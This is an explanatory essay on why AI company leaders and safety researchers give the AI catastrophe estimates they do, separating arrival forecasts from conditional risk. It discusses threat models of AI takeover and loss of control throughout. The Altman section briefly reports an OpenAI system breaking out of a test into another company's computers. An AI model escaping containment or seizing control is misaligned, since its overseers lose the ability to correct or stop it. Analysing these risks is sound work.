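# Why leaders of frontier AI companies who expect AGI within years give moderate estimates of catastrophe

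## What do "AGI within years" and "a 25 percent chance" refer to?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Three companies lead the attempt to build it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude; Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three men expect AGI, or something close to it, within a few years. They also accept that it could end in catastrophe, but any odds they give are moderate. Amodei's 25 percent is the best-known figure, while Hassabis says only that the risk is "non-zero".

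Many listeners find these beliefs hard to reconcile. Those who think AI is overwhelmingly dangerous expect a far higher estimate from someone who expects AGI soon, while those who think the danger is science fiction wonder why that person gives an estimate at all. The beliefs are puzzling partly because both the date and the percentage are less precise than they sound.

### Where the bar for AGI sits

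"Most intellectual tasks" is a loose phrase, and speakers mean different things by it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei uses a stricter term of his own, "powerful AI", for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer with an internet connection. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or as a team. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could be one or two years away, but that it could also be considerably further off.

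Hassabis instead emphasizes the ability to come up with questions and theories. In a discussion with Amodei, transcribed in Versolexis' *Full discussion*, he describes this as harder than solving a problem someone has already posed, and he wants AGI to be able to do both.

A difference like this can move a forecast by years even when the forecasters agree about progress. Suppose two people both expect AI to solve almost any clearly stated scientific problem by 2028, but to need until 2032 to produce worthwhile theories of its own. (The years are invented.) The one who defines AGI as solving such problems will say it is about two years away, and the one who requires original theories will say six. A newspaper would mistakenly report this as a disagreement about how fast AI is progressing.

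AI could also do great harm before either date. Software that finds security holes or helps someone design a pathogen can be dangerous whether or not it could have come up with general relativity. Whether AI meets that bar matters more for the far-reaching changes the leaders have in mind when they talk about AGI. Hassabis has said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported.

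### What could go badly

Two terms recur in any account of the risks. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Poor alignment is one way to lose control, but some of the worst outcomes need no misaligned AI at all. A figure for "AI risk" may cover any of these:

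- Extinction. Every human dies, whether because an AI system brings it about or because people use AI to make something that kills everyone.
- Permanent loss of control. People may survive, even comfortably, but AI systems decide what happens and nobody can take the decision back.
- Mass-casualty misuse. Terrorists or others use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon or wreck vital infrastructure. Millions could die and civilisation could still recover.
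- Seizure of power by a few. A dictator or a company uses AI to dominate everybody else. Here the AI may do exactly what its owner wants, which is the trouble.
- Severe economic disruption. AI takes part peacefully in the economy, and the result is mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.

Amodei's essay covers mostly the same outcomes and adds a category for the indirect effects of very rapid change. The outcomes overlap and differ enormously in severity. Few people would call a deep economic slump "doom", but some would describe it as things going badly.

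One person can give quite different probabilities for neighbouring items on the list. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published several such estimates in 2023. As *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out, he gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. Takeover accounts for only 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars. A journalist could have accurately reported either 20 or 46 percent as Christiano's estimate of AI catastrophe.

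### p(doom) and the people who dislike it

Such a number is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The earliest known use is in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong by Tim Tyler, a sceptical programmer. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that scaring people was good marketing. Mostly AI researchers and LessWrong readers used the term until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous scientists, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, began to warn the public.

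Few people who are asked for their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, like the question. "I really hate that term," Amodei told an interviewer on stage before giving his 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases Hassabis as calling it nonsense to put a probability on the risk. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds), wishes people would stop trading these figures. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaints that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how AI works, that most lack the forecasting training to express such a number meaningfully, and that in practice the figure serves as a sort of astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy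 they think would prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give an interviewer a number because he had little confidence in his answer and thought the custom of asking makes such numbers look more important than they are.

Shendruk (2026), a critic outside the field, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and points out that nobody has measured or calculated anything. Some of the best-known people who give estimates would agree. Hinton, who has said 10 to 20 percent, described anyone who offers such probabilities as "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Christiano told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next.

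This objection is correct, and more careful wording can't remove it, because there are no past AGIs from which to calculate a rate. Amodei's 25 percent is a hunch, and it is poor evidence about the future. It is still informative because it is fairly good evidence of what he believes while he runs Anthropic and decides what to build next.

Vagueness is a separate problem, and speakers can fix it. In the opening paragraph of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers specifies that he means extinction by AI. Most publicly stated p(doom) estimates don't specify the outcome, the period, or whether the speaker is assuming that AGI arrives.

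### Which outcome, by when, and assuming what?

Two estimates from inside Anthropic are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. In September 2025, Amodei, the chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a year later Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. These figures don't establish which man is more worried, since Hubinger might well put more than 25 percent on things going really, really badly, and Amodei might put less than 10 percent on extinction.

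Reporters have interpreted Amodei's figure differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and put him at 10 to 25 percent. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean something wider, including threats to the systems that society runs on and badly misused AI. The wider reading seems better because it fits his words, and because his essay treats an AI that turns on humanity as one danger among several. But he was answering a question about p(doom), which many people hear as a question about extinction, so the narrow reading is not absurd.

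A p(doom) estimate can depend as much on which causes it counts as on which outcomes it counts. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives a p(doom) of 2.6 percent, which covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The same writer puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent.

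The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the period the forecast covers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to tie a forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems forecast defined disasters. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, so the upper limit is ten times higher with twenty more years. Harford notes that waiting for the deadline doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Deadlines can also change when other people repeat a figure. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but Shendruk restates his forecast as one for 2030.

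The assumption about AGI is the easiest of the three to overlook. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things that people mean by "p(doom)". One is the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, and another is the chance that we die shortly after AGI, given that somebody builds it. These can be very different for someone who doubts that AGI is coming. A person who believes that current methods will never produce AGI, but that AGI would be very hard to align if it came, can sincerely give a tiny chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a high chance of catastrophe if AGI is built.

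A reader's comment under King's post proposes separating two questions, how likely AGI is by a given date and how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives. The first answer is the arrival probability, and the second is the conditional risk. A total risk figure combines them, so someone who is confident that AGI is coming but fairly calm about it can give the same total as someone who doubts it is coming but is terrified of it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a total of about 20 percent in 2023. The inputs included an even chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity on a large scale. In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a figure of 50 percent, but on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence.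 Bengio's figure is a total and Irving's is conditional, so their views may be closer than the figures are.

Amodei did not say whether his 25 percent was conditional on powerful AI arriving. He gave the remaining 75 percent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a future in which AI stalls or is merely useful. So he was probably assuming that powerful AI arrives, which would make his figure close to a conditional risk, though he may have just been speaking loosely on stage.

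An estimate of conditional risk also assumes something about what people will do once they see the danger. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15 percent, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. He thought it would be more like 50 percent without any such effort. Amodei similarly writes in his essay that the odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully", so his 25 percent may already include a guess about how well companies and governments will behave.

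## What have the leaders of the three companies said?

Only Amodei has given a numerical estimate of the risk. Interviewers have pressed Hassabis and Altman for one, and both have declined. News reports often group the three together anyway, partly because they all once signed the same one-sentence statement about AI risk.

In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) covered the statement under a headline that put the risk "on par with" those two, which is more than the signatories had committed themselves to. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who thought extinction had a one-in-a-thousand chance could sign it as comfortably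 as someone who thought it was likely.

### Amodei's numbers and dates

Amodei has been giving figures since at least July 2023. When an interviewer asked him about existential risk at a Fortune conference in Utah that month, he sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they would come. He said bias and misinformation were already here. He thought that in a couple of years models would know enough biology and engineering to help people do "very bad things" that they couldn't have done before. Later, models would act in the world instead of just producing text, and these might become hard to stop or control. He described existential risk as the extreme end of that worry and advised the audience not to "freak out" about it yet.

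The interviewer then asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei guessed things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He didn't say what going wrong meant. The conversation had started from existential risk, so he probably had something very grave in mind, but his words would also cover much less serious outcomes. He didn't give a year for powerful AI either, and placed the worst dangers only "at the end of that exponential".

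By June 2025 his range had become 10 to 25 percent. Axios described him as "on the record" with it but didn't say when or where he had given it. The 25 percent he gave a Washington audience that September was therefore the top of a range already attributed to him. In May 2026, according to a published summary of his interview with Bloomberg, he put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 percent and argued that Anthropic's work lowers it. The phrase "civilisational collapse" may be the summary's rather than his. Shontell (2026) still gave his range as 10 to 25 percent in September 2026, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

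The top of the range has therefore risen by five percentage points since 2023, and the bottom hasn't moved. That change is too small to support a conclusion, given that the numbers are hunches and three different terms have been used for the outcome.

Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI are clearer from 2025 onwards. In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded at Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, reminded him of what he had told her in Paris the year before. He had said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. Amodei replied that he didn't think this would turn out to be "that far off".

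He reasoned that models good at writing code and doing AI research would help build the next models, which would be better at both. Some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model produced. He thought a model might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Making chips and training models would still take time, so he could imagine the process lasting a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer. Later in the session he said that AI better than people at everything might be one to two years away, "maybe a little longer". Counting from January 2026, that means roughly 2027, the later half of the Paris forecast, or a little later.

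He also told the Davos audience that he was not a doomer, meaning someone who believes that nobody can do anything about the danger or that doom is "the most likely outcome". Somebody who gives 25 percent can consistently reject both beliefs. He can also call the odds good, as he did in his essay that month, because a person can consider three-to-one odds good and still think that the remaining quarter is an emergency. At Davos he called the situation "such a crisis" that people should be devoting almost all of their effort to getting through it.

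Amodei has also forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a claim often quoted alongside his 25 percent estimate. He stood by it at Davos, where he told Minton Beddoes that job losses would lag behind the technology because labour markets adapt and replacing people takes time. This forecast, too, has been exaggerated in retelling. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones.

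### Hassabis and the meaning of "non-zero"

Hassabis's estimate of when AGI will arrive has hardly changed. In 2025 he gave even odds of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human by the end of the decade, and at Davos a year later he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". He was impressed by progress in coding and mathematics, but pointed out that answers in those fields are easy to check. Testing a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may require a slow experiment. He thought AI might still need "one or two missing ingredients" before it could come up with its own theories. His definition of AGI also includes working robots, whereas Amodei's definition of powerful AI does not require a body.

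Even he varies the date. In the same discussion, in January 2026, he described his timelines as "five to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036. Elsewhere he has said "2030, plus or minus a year". Even odds by 2030 leave half the probability for later, so the three statements don't flatly contradict one another, though they give different impressions. Together they suggest a date around 2030, and quite possibly some years after.

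Hassabis has described the risk only as "non-zero". At Davos he said that making AI technically safe was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He was sure people would solve it if the best minds could collaborate, but said it would be much harder if separate projects raced each other. He gave no probability of having the time and space, so his remarks are compatible with a risk of 2 percent or of 50 percent. In the same session he wished for a slightly slower pace, which suggests that he was not counting on having enough time.

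He also has worries that most definitions of "doom" don't cover. One is that bad actors could turn AI to harmful ends, a danger he says DeepMind's founders foresaw 15 years ago. The one that keeps him up at night, though, is what happens to people's sense of meaning and purpose if AI does their work, which he suspects may be harder to solve than sharing out the money.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement. When Fortune asked her in 2026 how likely human extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero", and added that anything beyond that would be guessing. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) quotes her attributing this answer to being an engineer. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

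When Hassabis calls the chance of catastrophe "non-zero", he rules out only zero and declines to give an estimate. Nobody can average his answer with Amodei's 25 percent or place it below. It is therefore a mistake to read him as the calm one of the three, even though "a non-zero chance" usually means a tiny one in everyday speech.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which owns DeepMind, thought by mid-2025 that AGI would take "a bit longer" than five years. Axios reported that he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic about p(doom). He said that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Pichai therefore separates the current danger from the danger that remains after people respond, but he gave no number for either.

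### Has Altman ever given a number?

Altman's forecasts are hard to compare with the others' because they are seldom about AGI. Late in 2024, according to Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic*, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means two or three thousand, superintelligence would arrive between 2030 and early 2033. He expected AGI sooner than most people did, but thought it would have "surprisingly little" effect on society and that the safety concerns people raise would not arise at that point. He places the dangerous threshold after AGI, so the probability of catastrophe given AGI would be the wrong estimate to ask him for.

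In June 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the AI industry was "building a brain for the world". That October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how long it would be before AI systems did 85 percent of the work of running a significant division of OpenAI. "Some small single-digit number of years," Altman said. He thought an AI would clearly run the whole company better than he does some day, and that OpenAI ought to be the first big company to have an AI chief executive. He expected people's trust to lag behind the technology.

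By September 2026, asking when AGI would arrive had almost stopped making sense at OpenAI. Co-founder Greg Brockman had greeted the company's new model, Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era". In an interview with Fortune that month, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted a definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work. He thought that arguing over whether AI had met this definition was pedantic and distracted people from the scale of what was happening.

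His remarks about the risk go back further and vary widely in tone. He once said that AI will "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. The line was still circulating in June 2026, when it was the subject of TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*. Taken literally, it puts his estimate above 50 percent, but it reads like a joke, and nothing he has said since supports it as a forecast. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", as quoted in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023). That phrase describes how bad the worst outcome would be but doesn't indicate how likely he thought it was.

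When TIME later brought up the phrase, Altman said he was confident that people could manage the danger as long as they were extremely vigilant, and that he expected AGI to go "fantastically well". At a New York Times event in late 2024, he said he trusted researchers to find a way to avoid disaster, but admitted that he was "a little bit too optimistic by nature".

In remarks published by Fast Company Middle East, he came close to giving a figure. He said that GPT-4 was not an existential threat but that nobody could be sure about GPT-9, and that "even if there's a small percentage chance of it being really bad", that deserves attention. He was arguing that a small chance would be enough to justify concern, but he didn't say the chance was small.

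On 30 July 2026, a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" but would not offer a figure or even a range. He said that anyone who could must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

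"Very low" is at least a rough estimate, unlike "non-zero", but it covers only extinction, while Amodei's 25 percent covers much more. It is also vague, since it can mean 3 percent to one person and one in a million to another. Altman knew about that summer's bad news when he spoke to TMZ. An OpenAI system had broken out of a test and into another company's computers, and the story was already public.

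Altman sounded graver in the autumn, when he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported a post in which he named two ways for AI to go very badly. People could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. He had already raised the worry about power in August, in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

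In October, Shontell (2026) wrote in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* that Altman considers a 10 percent risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable. The 10 percent figure was not Altman's own. It apparently comes from Hubinger's estimate, which Shontell had already tied to 2030 in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*.

Altman's answer does imply a limit on his own estimate, though. He told Shontell that nobody should take a risk like that, and insisted that OpenAI had not done so and would not. If he meant both, he must believe that OpenAI's own work has less than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2030. This is the tightest numerical limit that his public statements support, but it is still loose. It doesn't cover other companies, the years after 2030, or catastrophes that leave survivors, and it relies on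 a journalist's paraphrase.

Percentages attributed to Altman circulate, but no recording, essay or interview has turned up in which he gives one. One online list of p(doom) values lists his only as ">0%", which is roughly accurate.

### The statements in order of date

| Date | Speaker | Arrival forecast | Risk statement | Outcome named | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman | – | A worst case, with no likelihood | "Lights-out for all of us" | Reported by Bove |
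| May 2023 | All three | – | Should be a global priority | Extinction | Center for AI Safety statement |
| July 2023 | Amodei | – | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" | Fortune conference, reported by Oreskovic |
| Late 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Faith that researchers will avoid it | Existential threat | Essay and New York Times event, reported by Windows Central |
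| 2025 | Amodei | Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 | – | – | Paris discussion, recalled at Davos |
| 2025 | Hassabis | Even odds by the end of the decade | – | – | Recalled at Davos |
| June 2025 | Amodei | – | 10 to 25 percent | AI destroys humanity, as the reporters defined it | Occasion not given, reported by Axios |
| September 2025 | Amodei | – | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | Washington summit, reported by Axios |
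| October 2025 | Altman | AI mostly running an OpenAI division within a few years | – | – | Live interview, Conversations with Tyler |
| January 2026 | Amodei | One to two years, "maybe a little longer" | Doom is not the likeliest outcome | Loss of control, misuse, job losses | Davos, World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Unchanged; also "five to 10 years" | "Very tractable" given time and space | Unsafe systems, misuse | Davos, World Economic Forum |
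| May 2026 | Amodei | – | 10 to 25 percent | Civilisational collapse | Bloomberg interview, from a summary |
| July 2026 | Altman | – | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Capitol Hill, TMZ |
| September 2026 | Altman | – | "Real risk" | Loss of control, concentrated power | Interview with Fortune; post reported by Scribner |
| October 2026 | Altman | – | 10 percent would be unacceptable | AI kills everyone by 2030 | Interview, paraphrased by Shontell |

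Every percentage in the table that is a speaker's own estimate of catastrophe is Amodei's, so the range of 10 to 25 percent reflects the opinion of only one of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2025 an Axios column said that "the very makers of AI" see a chance of one in ten, or maybe one in five, that it wipes out our species. The column had two executives' numbers to support this, Amodei's and that of Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer and had said up to 20 percent. It also quoted Pichai, but he had given no figure.

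Critics attribute such figures to commercial interest, arguing that a frightening product sounds powerful. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, found that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

The table also shows that Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has changed little over time. In July 2023 he said 10 or 20 percent, while telling people not to panic about dangers at the far end of an exponential. By 2026 he thought AI that outperforms people at everything could be a year or two away, and his range was 10 to 25 percent.

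## How much of the risk figure depends on when AGI arrives?

Amodei's expected dates for AGI can directly account for very little of his 25 percent risk estimate. He is already confident that powerful AI is coming, so becoming more certain of it couldn't raise the estimate much. An early arrival can still add to the risk indirectly, because having less time to prepare would make AGI more dangerous.

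### Multiplying two probabilities

A total risk figure combines the arrival probability and the conditional risk:

Total risk by a date = arrival probability by that date × conditional risk

This leaves out catastrophes that come before AGI, such as a pandemic engineered with a weaker model. It also assumes that the catastrophe follows AGI soon enough to happen before the same date.

Suppose that Amodei's 25 percent is a total. If he thinks powerful AI is 80 to 100 percent likely to arrive in the period he has in mind, then the risk if it does arrive is between 25 percent and a little over 31 percent (25 / 0.8 = 31.25), whatever year he expects. If his figure already assumed that powerful AI arrives, as seems likelier, then the risk given arrival is 25 percent and the total is between 20 and 25 percent.

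Suppose he starts with an 80 percent probability that AGI arrives, then becomes certain that it will. His total risk estimate rises from 25 to about 31 percent, and no further news about dates can raise it. If he instead doubles his estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, the total doubles to 50 percent.

A sceptic's risk figure depends much more on when AGI is expected to arrive. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, puts the total risk at 3 percent. If that person comes to think arrival is 90 percent likely, the total rises to 27 percent. Expected dates can therefore account for a large difference in estimates between company leaders and people who doubt that AGI is coming, but a much smaller one between the leaders and others who also expect it.

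### A later date and a higher risk

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, expects powerful AI later than Amodei does but is more worried about it. In an early 2026 response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, about a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years and about a 50 percent chance within eight. Amodei's forecast at the time was one to two years, or a little longer. Greenblatt still put the chance of AI takeover at around 40 percent.

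His estimate also covers a narrower set of outcomes than Amodei's. He defines takeover as misaligned AI systems acquiring power or resources in ways that people would mostly consider illegitimate, with or without violence. That excludes a dictator with an obedient AI or a terrorist with an engineered virus, though Amodei could describe either as things going "really, really badly". Their views therefore differ by more than the gap between 40 and 25 percent.

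The risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives is always at least as high as the total risk, because arrival can't be more than 100 percent likely. Greenblatt's estimate of this conditional risk must be at least 40 percent, while Amodei's is at most about 31 percent if he is 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive. Greenblatt is more pessimistic mainly because he doubts that current methods would work on systems vastly more capable than people, and he thinks automated research could produce such systems quickly.

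Counting only the next three years would reverse their order. If Greenblatt's 40 percent applies whenever powerful AI arrives, his total for that period is only 10 percent, because he gives arrival by then a 25 percent chance. If Amodei thought arrival within three years was 90 percent likely (he has given no such figure) and kept his conditional risk of 25 percent, his total would be about 22 percent. That is more than twice Greenblatt's, though Amodei's long-run estimate would still be much lower.

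### The public dispute of September 2026

Several more estimates came out in September 2026, during an argument that began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a post on X that day, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

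In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, leaders' public estimates may be lower than the ones they actually hold.

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and gave his ten-year estimate of over 10 percent in the same post. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, which may be why some people later repeated Hubinger's estimate as a forecast for 2030.

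Hubinger considered the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported. He worried that AI might soon improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity, though he didn't explain how it would kill everyone. His figure therefore combines the chance that much stronger systems arrive by 2036 with the chance that they then cause extinction. If he thinks their arrival is 80 percent likely, he must put the risk of extinction once they arrive at 12.5 percent or more.

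Hubinger and Greenblatt may nearly agree, even though Hubinger's estimate is far lower than Greenblatt's 40 percent, because most of the gap comes from estimating different outcomes. Greenblatt's 40 percent is for an AI takeover. Greenblatt has separately guessed that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies a 10 percent chance of extinction. The two estimates also cover different periods, since Greenblatt allows up to three centuries after the takeover for extinction to happen.

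Many people were shocked that someone would keep working on a technology while giving it these odds. Axios pointed out that researchers can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the replies from Coxon's colleagues shocked him more than the resignation. He also remembered hearing about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer's mistake about the date is not evidence about how dangerous such a system would be when it came.

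The dispute gives only limited support to Coxon's claim about executives. Hubinger confirmed that people inside Anthropic sincerely fear extinction. But he is a senior researcher who said so openly, and his estimate of "over 10 percent" is compatible with Amodei's public range. Nobody produced a higher private figure from Amodei, Altman or Hassabis.

### Christiano's three-year estimate

Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, the day after Coxon resigned. The foundation also gave him a seat on the committee that oversees safety across the company. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

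In the same statement, Christiano estimated the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. That leaves 11 percentage points for the second and third years, an average of about 5.5 a year, so he expects the annual risk to rise. He thinks fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years, and that superintelligence could follow within about six months.

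These numbers depend heavily on dates because the deadline is so close. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover, with no deadline. If his estimate of the eventual risk hasn't changed, he now places about two-thirds of it in the three years to September 2029. He may also have become more pessimistic overall, since he cited both the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. The percentages alone don't show whether he thinks takeover is more likely or only expects it sooner.

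### The earliest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

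Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The group changed its dates mainly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways and mostly got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model, which allows automation to speed up progress further, gave a median as early as February 2027.

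In a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of things going horribly wrong at 70 percent, and his median date for superintelligence was 2029. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Don't misread what the 70% means* that Kokotajlo meant a catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and corrected himself to say that extinction is only one possible outcome. A month later, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thought loss of control was more likely than not if companies and countries kept racing.

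Amodei and Kokotajlo thus expected extremely capable AI at around the same time, but Kokotajlo's risk figure was nearly three times as high and covered fewer kinds of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's dates were for superintelligence, which is more advanced than Amodei's "powerful AI," so if anything he expected comparable systems sooner. But greater certainty that powerful AI would arrive could raise Amodei's figure from 25 percent to about 31 percent at most, so nearly all of the gap must come from how likely each thought catastrophe would be if such AI arrived.

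| Person | Expected arrival | Risk figure | Outcome | Period for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer" (January 2026) | 10 to 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly"; civilisational collapse | Not given |
| Greenblatt | Powerful AI: 25 percent within 3 years, 50 percent within 8 (early 2026) | About 40 percent | Takeover by misaligned AI | Not given |
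| Hubinger | Not given | Over 10 percent | Human extinction | Ten years from September 2026 |
| Christiano | Full automation of AI research in several months to several years (September 2026) | 4 percent; 15 percent | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence: median 2029 (July 2026); superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (November 2026) | 70 percent | AI systems take control | Not given |

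### What can so few people show?

These five people's estimates show that someone can expect AGI early without giving a high risk figure. Comparing Greenblatt with Amodei is enough to show this, since Greenblatt expects powerful AI later but gives a higher probability to a worse outcome. Five people are too few to establish what experts in general believe, and their estimates don't show which of them is right.

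They also did not form their views independently. Hubinger works for Amodei, Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. All five spend much of their time thinking about this danger and chose to publish a number for it. Someone who considers the risk negligible has less reason to publish one.

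A survey from February 2026 has a larger but also selective sample. The organisers of a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The risk estimate matches the top of Amodei's range, although most respondents expected AGI several years later than he did.

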